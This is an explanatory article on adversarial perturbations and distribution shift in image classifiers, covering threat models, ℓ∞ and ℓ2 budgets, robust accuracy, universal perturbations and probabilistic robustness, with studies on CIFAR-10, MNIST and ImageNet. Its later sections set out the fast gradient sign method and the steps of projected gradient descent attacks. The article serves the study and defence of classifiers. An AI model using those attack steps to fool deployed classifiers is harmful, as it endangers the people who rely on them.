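# Adversarial input perturbations and natural distribution shift: how a chosen change to the input differs from a random one

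## What are an adversarial perturbation and a distribution shift?

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on new examples from the same source as its training data. A model that does well on that test can still fail in use. Sometimes the inputs have changed since training, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or fog settles in front of a camera. Researchers call this kind of change in the data a distribution shift. Other times, an attacker has altered the input. An alteration chosen to change the model's prediction is called an adversarial perturbation. Much of the research on both concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

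### A classifier and its errors

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, each belonging to one of ten classes such as frog or truck. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers treat each photograph as a point in a space with 3,072 coordinates, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and changing the picture moves the point. A classifier f divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and its prediction f(x) for an image x is the class of the region that contains x.

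Most points in that space look like static. The training distribution, p, describes which images turn up and how often. Conventionally, the training and test examples are all drawn independently from p, an assumption abbreviated to i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). The test error is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong. Goodfellow recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that models began to match human scores on several benchmarks of this kind in about 2013. Before then, models made mistakes too often for anyone to be interested in causing one deliberately.

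*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines the error set E as all the points in input space that the classifier labels wrongly. The test error is P[x ∈ E] for x drawn from p, the distribution of ordinary images. E is fixed once training ends, but the error rate also depends on where the inputs come from. A classifier with a low test error under p may therefore do badly under another distribution that puts more probability on E.

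### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs a model was trained on and the distribution it receives in use. Four kinds come up often. A common corruption is a generic degradation of the image, such as noise, blur or fog, that does not depend on the model. A change of style keeps the objects but renders them differently, as when a model trained on cartoons has to label photographs. Newly collected data come from a source that was absent from training, such as another hospital or another set of wildlife cameras. A changed mix of subgroups keeps the same sources but in different proportions.

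*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describes both new sources and changed proportions by treating the data as a mixture of domains. Each domain d (a hospital, a camera, a region) has its own distribution P_d and a weight q_d, and the training distribution is the weighted sum Σ q_d P_d. If the weights change but every domain was present in training, the subgroup mix has shifted. If weight moves to domains that had none in training, the data come from a new source. A change in the subgroup mix can greatly affect accuracy even though the model was trained on every domain. On satellite photographs, one classifier in the benchmark labelled land use correctly for 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, although its training data included both regions.

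A distribution shift is a change in the data, and it does not always lower a model's accuracy. Koh and colleagues selected only datasets on which accuracy dropped, but they also list others on which it hardly changed, such as road scenes from different locations.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

The phrase "adversarial example" has a narrow and a broad meaning, and authors do not always say which they have in mind.

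The narrow meaning of "adversarial example" came first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used the term for an image that a network had classified correctly until they added a tiny, deliberately computed change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define it formally. Given a natural input x, a measure of distance D and a small number ε, an input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Many papers also require that the model classified x correctly, while some require only that x and x′ receive different labels. The narrow meaning is still in use, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from it.

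OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. This definition doesn't require an original image or limit the size of the change. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the Szegedy paper and later co-wrote the blog post, prefers this version. He gives the example of a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He had altered no pixels, but he counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. An input can also be an adversarial example if it fails to fool the model. Otherwise, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% and couldn't be used to compare models.

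On the broad definition, if a shopper happened to take the same photograph, it would have the same pixels and get the same wrong tag, but it would not be an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept this consequence outright in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They count an input as adversarial because an adversary supplied it, not because the input is special in itself.

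Where an input comes from affects what the model will receive next. The shopper's next photograph will probably be an easy one, but an attacker who has found an input the model gets wrong can, as Goodfellow points out, send it again at every visit. Attackers also react to the model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) noted in *Adversarial Classification* that learning methods built for drifting data let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier, as it does when there is an attacker.

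*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that induces misclassification or misbehaviour. This definition falls between the two meanings. It sets no limit on the size of the modification, but it does require a successful modification, so the apple would not qualify.

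### Threat models, norms and budgets

An attacker with no restrictions can always succeed, for example by replacing the frog with a truck or tampering with the computer that runs the classifier. Any claim that a model withstands attack therefore needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses the same three categories.

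An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock, for example, must be mistaken specifically for a person with access. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, with full access to the model's internals, to black-box, with at most the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Attacks also differ in what the attacker may change and when. Adversarial perturbations change the inputs to a trained model, while tampering with the training data is called poisoning.

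The permitted actions define a perturbation set: all the changed versions of an input that the attacker may submit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, write Δ for the allowed changes δ, so that the attacker may submit x + δ for any δ in Δ. The set need not have anything to do with size. For a malicious program trying to slip past a detector, it contains every rewrite that still does the damage. For images, however, researchers nearly always limit the size of δ, and they measure size with a norm, a rule that assigns a length to a list of numbers. Two norms dominate:

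- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), with n = 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the threat model permits. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 under ℓ2. Image files store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each of a pixel's three colour values by at most 8, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128.

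The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once. If all 3,072 values change by the full 8 steps, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. That ℓ2 budget allows a single colour value to change by half its range if no other value changes, but a change that large exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so a robustness score is hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

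Goodfellow's reason for using norms to limit perturbations is that they let researchers reuse existing labels, not that they keep the changes invisible. Scoring a classifier on a new image requires knowing the right answer, and asking people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. If the new image is close enough to a labelled one, the old label should still apply. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct label.

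The choice of norm matters for the same reason. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 recognisable, but the noise had an ℓ2 length of 4.8, which is more than the ℓ2 distance of 2.83 between the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9. Under ℓ∞ the noise is the smaller change, as it should be, at 0.3 compared with at least 0.76 for a change of digit. He left out the digit 1 because many 1s look like 7s.

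### Corruption robustness and robust accuracy

Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy over randomly drawn corruptions. Ford and colleagues write q for the distribution of corrupted images, such as test photographs with random noise added, and define it as

P[x ∉ E], with x drawn from q.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) draw a corruption c from a set C, ideally at the frequency with which it occurs in the world, and apply it to an image x. They then average P[f(c(x)) = y] over the draws, where f is the classifier and y is the true label. This average is simple to measure by corrupting the test images and counting the correct answers.

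Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation:

P[f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ], with (x, y) drawn from p.

The attacker chooses a separate δ for each image, and the model fails on an image if any allowed δ causes an error. When Δ limits the norm of δ to ε, robust accuracy is equivalently P[d(x, E) > ε], where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error. This is the probability that an ordinary image has no error within distance ε. An image that the model already gets wrong lies at distance zero, so robust accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for most networks, so researchers run attacks and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have found more errors.

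Both measures assume that the change leaves the true label intact. If fog is dense enough to hide a frog, "frog" is no longer clearly the right answer. Benchmark designers choose ε so that the label should hold for every image, but evidence suggests that it sometimes doesn't. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading network had misclassified. It classed 727 of them, more than a quarter, as invalid because the attack had either made the original object imperceptible or introduced the likeness of a different one, so some of the errors the benchmark counts as model failures come from invalid images.

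The assumption can also fail in a way that makes a model look better than it is. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images so that human labellers put them in a different class but the model's prediction stayed the same. This worked even on models with a mathematical proof that no change of that size could alter the prediction. A standard robustness score counts these unchanged predictions as correct, although they are wrong.

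### From spam filters to image networks

Attacks on classifiers predate the image networks that made them famous. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalised for each feature of a message they alter. Real spammers were already inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Biggio and Roli date the field from that work and object to later papers that date it from 2014, while Vassilev and colleagues trace an early instance to 1988. In 2013 Biggio's group and Szegedy's independently used optimisation to compute changes that cause classification errors. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs that a network had recognised correctly so that it labelled them "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result drew so much attention that "robustness" often came to mean only robustness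 to attack, as Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019. They distinguished small changes tailored to one classifier from the noise, blur and weather that can affect any camera's images, and built the ImageNet-C benchmark to measure robustness to the latter.

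## What changes when the input change is chosen rather than drawn at random?

Fog and adversarial perturbations alter a picture in different ways, and only the perturbation is chosen for its effect on the classifier. Fixing the set of permitted changes and varying only how a change is selected from it isolates the effect of that choice.

### Three error rates over one set of changes

The error rate of a classifier f depends on how the change δ is picked from a set Δ of changes that may be made to any image. The change can be drawn at random under a rule r, for example with equal chances, or someone can choose it, either before or after seeing the image.

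- The random error is P[f(x + δ) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from p and δ drawn from r. Nobody picks.
- The universal error is the largest value of P[f(x + δ) ≠ y] that any single δ in Δ can produce. An attacker picks one change and adds it to every image.
- The per-input error is one minus robust accuracy, or P[f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ in Δ]. An attacker sees each image before picking.

The random error never exceeds the universal error, because an average can't be larger than the largest value being averaged. The universal error never exceeds the per-input error, because an attacker who can pick a new change for each image can also pick the same one every time.

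A chosen change can cause far more errors than a random one. Suppose there are 100 images and 100 allowed changes, and on each image exactly one of the changes makes the model err. A random change then causes an error 1% of the time, while an attacker who picks a change for each image succeeds on all 100. The universal error, which is the highest error rate that any single change causes across all the images, is 100% if the same change works on every image and 1% if each image has a different damaging change. A test with random changes gives an average error rate of 1% in both cases.

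If all 100 failures instead fall on one image, the model gets that image wrong and the other 99 right under every change. The random error is still 1%, and the per-input error is now 1% too. A random error of 1% is therefore compatible with a per-input error anywhere from 1% to 100%.

If, for every image, 1% of the changes work, the attacker can find one by trying changes at random. The chance that at least one of 500 independent random tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and 69 tries already give better than even odds. This assumes that the attacker can tell which try worked, because they have a copy of the model or can see its answers. An attacker who has only one attempt and can't test it first has a 1% chance of success.

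Ordinary noise also produces many variations of an input. If a camera takes 500 noisy frames of the same frog, the classifier will almost certainly mislabel at least one, but it will label about 495 correctly. The attacker discards those 495 and submits one of the others. If only one change in a million caused an error, 500 random tries would have about a 0.05% chance of finding one, and the attacker would need a better search method than guessing.

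### The same rotations, selected in different ways

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) ran this comparison on real classifiers. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size in each direction (3 pixels for CIFAR-10), the kinds of change that any hand-held camera makes. They measured accuracy under one random change, under the worst of ten random changes, and under the worst of 775 combinations on a grid of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts. The table shows results for classifiers with standard training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

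| Dataset | Unchanged images | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of 775 grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The range of angles and shifts is the same in every column after the first. On CIFAR-10, rotating and shifting at random lowers accuracy by about 32 percentage points, and selecting the worst case lowers it by another 58. Even the last column may overstate the models' accuracy, since a finer grid could find more errors.

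To check whether the errors came from rotation cutting off the corners of the pictures, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border around each image, wide enough that nothing left the frame. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.2% under a random change and still fell below 7% when the change was chosen from the grid.

Real failures are spread less evenly across images than in the toy case. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 60.9% chance of surviving a random change, only 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7%, would survive ten independent ones. The measured figure was 20.1%, so some images must be much more likely to survive than others. Engstrom and colleagues found this directly by counting the damaging grid points for each image. Most images had only a few, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more of the grid points.

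Ten blind tries at the angle and shift also lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more than a gradient search with full access to the network. The blind tries brought accuracy down to 20.1%, while 200 steps following the gradient of the model's loss left it at 62.7%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the gradient search gets stuck on them. This is not usually a problem when searching over small changes to pixel values.

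Choosing the input change also matters during training. Engstrom and colleagues trained some models on randomly rotated and shifted images. They trained others on only the highest-loss version out of ten random ones for each image. On ImageNet, random training raised accuracy on the grid from 31.4% to 32.9%, while worst-of-ten training raised it to 52.8%. Random training helped much more on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%, but worst-of-ten training still did better, at 69.2%. Worst-of-ten training was about six times slower because it required extra passes through the network.

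### One change for every image

An attacker who has to prepare a change before seeing the image can exploit only the universal error. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that this error can be very large, which is not obvious, since a change that fools the model on one photograph might not fool it on another.

The algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time and builds up a single perturbation v. If v already changes the model's prediction on an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it adds to v the smallest extra change that would change the prediction, then brings the sum back within the size limit. It keeps going through the set until v changes the prediction on enough of the images.

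On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 changed the prediction for 85% of the validation images. A random perturbation of the same length did so for 10%. Both changes were small, since the average image has a length of about 50,000. These percentages aren't quite error rates, because they include changed predictions on images that the model had already labelled wrongly.

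An attacker can compute a perturbation from one set of images and add it to others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 500 training images, fewer than one per class, to compute a perturbation that changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions on new photographs. The attacker also does not need the exact model. A perturbation built for the VGG-19 network changed more than half of the predictions of each of five other networks.

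This is probably because the damaging directions at different images resemble one another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest damaging change for many images and found that most of these changes lay close to a small subspace. They then drew a random change of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional version of that subspace, and it altered 38% of predictions on fresh images. So a random change can be nearly four times as damaging when it is drawn from a well-chosen subspace rather than from the whole input space.

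### An attack is a distribution shift that depends on the model

Selecting a change separately for each image sounds unlike a distribution shift, which concerns the whole population of inputs. Mathematically, though, the per-input error is the error under a particular shift:

P[f(x + δ) ≠ y for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] = max P[f(x′) ≠ y], with (x′, y) drawn from Q.

The probability on the left is over ordinary images, and the maximum on the right is over every distribution Q obtained from p by moving each input by at most ε and keeping its label. These are the distributions within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of ε from p. The ∞ means that ε limits the longest move rather than the average one.

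The proof has two steps. First, we move each image that has an error within ε onto that error and leave the other images where they are. The resulting images form one of the permitted distributions Q, and the model's error rate on it is exactly the per-input error. Second, no permitted Q can give a higher error rate. Each point in Q started as an ordinary image at most ε away, so the model can be wrong at that point only if the original image had an error within ε.

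*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves the result for plain classification error. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) extend it to general loss functions and supply the technical conditions, which earlier work had often omitted. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits the discovery to Gao and coauthors in 2017 and notes that adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss in the formula.

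The limit has to apply to every input separately. If it applied only to the average move, an attacker could leave 99 images alone and move the hundredth by 100ε. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that withstanding shifts limited only on average is a stricter requirement than withstanding shifts limited for each input.

An attack is therefore a distribution shift, but the distribution Q that achieves the maximum depends on the classifier f. An attack moves images towards the errors of the classifier it targets, whereas fog changes the images in the same way whichever classifier receives them.

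### Who moves first

Because Q depends on f, it matters whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution over inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them, as they would for fog. If the attack uses the model's parameters, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn, because retraining the model changes the attack. Several research groups built detectors that recognised adversarial images by their statistics, which works as long as the attacker commits first. Carlini and Wagner later broke many of these detectors.

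A toy example shows how retraining can backfire. Each image is a single number. Frogs and trucks are equally common, with frogs spread evenly between 0 and 100 and trucks between 110 and 210. The attacker may move any image by at most 10, and the model calls everything below 105 a frog. An attacker who knows this moves the frogs above 95 up by 10 and the trucks below 115 down by 10. The model then misclassifies all of these images, which make up 5% of the total.

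Suppose the attacker then stops adapting. The moved frogs lie between 105 and 110 and the moved trucks between 100 and 105, where there are no other images. The defender retrains, labels the strip from 100 to 105 "truck" and the strip from 105 to 110 "frog", and makes no errors on the attacked images or the originals. But the attacker can now move every frog above 90 into the truck strip and every truck below 120 into the frog strip. If the attacker adapts again, the error is 10%, twice what it was before the retraining.

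Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something similar, if milder, on a real network, VGG-F. A universal perturbation altered 93.7% of its predictions. They computed ten such perturbations and continued training the network, adding one of the ten to each of about half the images. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still altered 76.2% of predictions. After a second round of retraining the figure was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. Training on ten fixed perturbations is weak because many others exist. Five that the researchers computed for GoogLeNet pointed in almost unrelated directions. Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the network changes, so the network does not train only against old ones.

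Choosing second is not always an advantage. In the toy case, the attacker could have moved the frogs between 90 and 100 up by 10 and the trucks between 110 and 120 down by 10, mixing them evenly in the strip from 100 to 110. Any model will mislabel at least half of the images there, so the error is at least 5% even if the defender sees this shift before choosing a model. The original cut at 105 keeps the error to at most 5% even if the attacker chooses last, so with these choices neither side gains by going second.

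Pydi and Jog prove that such a pair of choices, a Nash equilibrium, exists for two-class problems in which the defender may assign any region of the input space to either class. This means that moving first is a disadvantage only if the first move is poor, and that some of the error under attack would remain whoever moved first. The disadvantage persists in practice because a defender who trains a network on photographs has no way to determine the best possible regions.

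Weather does not respond to changes in the model. If an operator adds foggy pictures to the training set, next winter's fog may still be thicker than last winter's, and accuracy may drop again. But the retraining won't have caused the thicker fog, and the fog won't be concentrated in the pictures that the new model tends to get wrong. The old foggy pictures therefore remain a reasonable guide to the new ones, and the average error on them is a reasonable estimate of future error.

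### Requiring correctness on most changes

Between the average and the worst case lies a compromise called probabilistic robustness, which requires the model to be right on most changes instead of all of them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, fix a tolerance ρ and count an image as a success if

P[f(x + δ) = y] ≥ 1 − ρ, with δ drawn from r.

With ρ = 0.01, an image passes if the model is right on at least 99% of random changes to it. The score is the share of images that pass. This test is stricter than the random error, in which many sturdy images can offset one fragile image, but looser than robust accuracy.

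Robey and colleagues train for this goal by drawing random changes to each image and minimising the average loss over roughly the share ρ of changes with the highest loss. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

| Training method | Unchanged images | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
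| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Probabilistic training gives the best score on random changes and barely lowers accuracy on unchanged images, while adversarial training lowers it by ten percentage points. Under attack, however, the probabilistically trained model is right on fewer than one image in a hundred. At least 87.8% of the test images (the second-to-last column minus the last) passed the 99% test even though the attack found a change that caused an error.

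In *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute the ranking on random changes. They object that Robey's score counts images the model misclassified before any change, so they rescore the methods on correctly classified images only. On CIFAR-10, 98.0% of those images pass the 99% test after adversarial training, and 92.6% pass after Robey's probabilistic training. Dividing the passes by the accuracy on unchanged images in Robey's own figures gives a similar result, about 98% for adversarial training and 94% for probabilistic training.

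Which count to use depends on the purpose. Robey's is more useful to someone who needs correct labels on noisy pictures, because a wrong label is just as bad for them if the model would have got the image wrong anyway. But adversarial training has another advantage whichever count is used. When Zhang and colleagues made the noise four times as strong as in training, adversarially trained models kept the right answer 94.9% of the time, compared with 68.3% for models trained by Robey's method. The difference in ordinary accuracy is too small to reverse that gap.

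Robey and colleagues also explain why their requirement can add so little error. They analyse two classes that form spherical Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with linear classifiers and changes of limited ℓ2 length. For any fixed ρ above zero, the extra error that probabilistic robustness causes for the best such classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so it nearly vanishes with thousands of dimensions. At ρ = 0, where every change counts, it does not shrink. In many dimensions a random change rarely moves the input far towards the other class, so ignoring a small share ρ of the changes is enough to exclude nearly all of those that do.

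Probabilistic robustness is enough if the changes come from a source that doesn't depend on the model, r resembles that source, and the system can tolerate an occasional error. Sensor noise in a factory camera might meet all three conditions. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable threshold, and for these a worst-case requirement would reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs to prevent errors that almost never happen.

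An attacker breaks the assumption that the source of the changes doesn't depend on the model. An image that passes at ρ = 0.01 may still be vulnerable to 1% of the changes in the set, and 500 random tries will find one of those about 99.3% of the time. A smaller ρ makes guessing slower, since at one in a million the attacker would need about a million random tries on average. It offers much less protection against an attacker who can use the model to work out which changes do damage. Recent training methods still trade robustness to random changes against robustness to attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to the most damaging examples during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under strong random changes from 77.0% to 80.6% but lowered accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 32.5%.

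## How does an attacker find a damaging change that random noise misses?

When only one change in many millions does damage, the attacker has to calculate it rather than guess. The simplest model to attack this way just adds up its inputs.

### A score with 3,072 terms

Suppose a model tells frogs from trucks by computing a score from the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

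Each weight is either +1 or −1, and the model answers "frog" when the score is above zero. An attacker may raise or lower every colour value by ε. To make the model answer "truck" for a picture of a frog, they lower each value with a weight of +1 and raise each value with a weight of −1. Each of the 3,072 changes lowers the score by ε, so the score falls by 3,072ε.

If a coin toss decides whether each of the 3,072 colour values goes up or down, most of the effects on the score cancel, and the average total effect is zero. Each toss contributes a variance of ε² and variances add, so the typical total effect is √3,072 × ε, or about 55ε. The chosen change alters every colour value by the same amount as the random one but moves the score about 55 times as far.

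Suppose an image of a frog has a score of 10. The chosen change brings the score to zero at ε = 10/3,072, or about 0.0033, which is less than one of the 255 colour steps in an image file. A change with random signs typically moves the score by only 1.7, even at a much larger ε of 8/255. Fewer than one in 200 million such changes would bring the score below zero.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, with d coordinates and weights of equal size, the most damaging change has d/√d = √d times the typical effect of a random one. Unequal weights make this ratio smaller, because a few coordinates then account for most of the effect. Under an ℓ2 limit, the ratio is √d whatever the weights. The most damaging change of a given length is parallel to the weight vector w. A random direction favours none of the d axes, so on average only 1/d of its squared length lies along w, and its typical effect is 1/√d of the maximum.

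Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this sum to explain adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are too linear, so the combined effect on the score keeps growing as images get larger, even though the limit on each coordinate stays the same. Earlier explanations had blamed overfitting and the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

### The fast gradient sign method

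A neural network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like one. Its loss L is a number that rises as the network gives the true class less probability. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each colour value, meaning how fast the loss rises as that value increases. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L

The last term is the weighted sum from the toy model, with slopes in place of weights. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the change that makes it largest is

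δ = ε · sign(∇L)

The fast gradient sign method, named by Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every input value by ε, raising those with a positive slope and lowering those with a negative slope. It is fast because the attacker computes all the slopes at once, with the same backward pass through the network that developers use in training.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The same kind of network still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images after training on images with random noise of ±ε. Training on fast gradient sign images cut the error to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so a noisy training image is often no harder for the network than the original.

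*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, with a slope that changes from one region of the input space to the next. The paper traced the straight line from an image to its fast gradient sign version and found that it crossed many regions, usually more than a line in a random direction did, so the slope is not constant along it. The attack can still work if the slopes along the line are similar enough for their effects to add up, but where they are not, a single step will overshoot or move in the wrong direction.

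### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), as the standard attack. Despite its name, it climbs the loss:

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value.
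2. Compute the gradient at that point and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the set. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means returning any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest end of the range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

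xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where Π stands for the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale. Take a red value of 120, which may then rise to at most 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and its slope is positive, the first step takes it to 127. The second takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the slope later turns negative, the value comes back down.

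Recomputing the gradient at each step makes an attack much stronger. In one study, a network classified 95.2% of unchanged images correctly, 32.7% after the fast gradient sign method, and 3.5% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with the same limit on the size of the change. Another network, trained on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack but none under PGD, so resisting a weak attack is poor evidence that a network will resist a stronger one.

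Some models fail almost immediately under attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) followed PGD step by step on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. After the first step, which used a quarter of the allowed perturbation, the network misclassified most of the images it had originally classified correctly. With 20 steps and three random starts, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to zero.

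A gradient search like this might get stuck on a low peak in the loss, as the one over rotations and shifts did. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, so extra restarts gain little in this setting. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher peaks, though they accept that isolated ones may exist.

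### How far noise has to go

The same gap appears in how large a change must be to alter the model's prediction. The decision boundary is the surface at which the prediction changes. Let r be the shortest distance from an image to this boundary, and d the number of values in the image. An attacker can reach the boundary with a change of size r. If the boundary is flat, a change in a random direction typically has to be about √d × r, because only about 1/√d of its length counts towards the boundary. (If the random direction leads away from the boundary, the opposite direction leads towards it.) The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and about 390 for ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels.

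Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d rule also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. A picture can therefore lie very close to an error and still withstand a lot of noise.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a damaging change for 94.2% of the images they gave to ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of those images, each up to ten times as long as the attack, and only 2.5% of the images failed under any of them. They also prove that, for a flat boundary at a fixed distance, the chance that noise of a given length crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Noise is therefore a very inefficient way to search for such errors, although the error rate under noise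 gives some information about how near they are.

Noise did more damage on CIFAR-10, where Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes at a time. About 2.6% of the attackable test images failed under noise five times as long as the attack, and 40.6% failed at ten times. Fewer dimensions should make noise more effective, but not by this much. If the boundary were flat in 3,072 dimensions, 2,000 random tries per image at ten times the shortest distance would succeed on only about three images in 100,000. Either the real boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack did not find the shortest change that crosses them. If the attack's changes were 50% longer than necessary, the same flat-boundary calculation would give a failure rate of about 20% for noise ten times as long as the attack.

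### Slight control over direction

Between pure noise and a free choice of direction, Fawzi and colleagues define semi-random noise. Chance picks m directions in the input space, and the attacker then looks for the shortest damaging change that combines them. With m = 1 this is a random direction, and with m = d it is an unrestricted attack. A random m-dimensional subspace captures on average m/d of the squared length of any fixed direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary. The distance to the boundary within the subspace is therefore about

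√(d/m) × r

If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who can combine 31 random directions out of 3,072 reduces the distance from about 55r to about 10r. Since r is often tiny, a change ten times as long may still be hard to see. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at various sizes and positions across a photograph. The lettering was invisible in the result, but it changed the network's answer. Those directions weren't random, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this demonstration.

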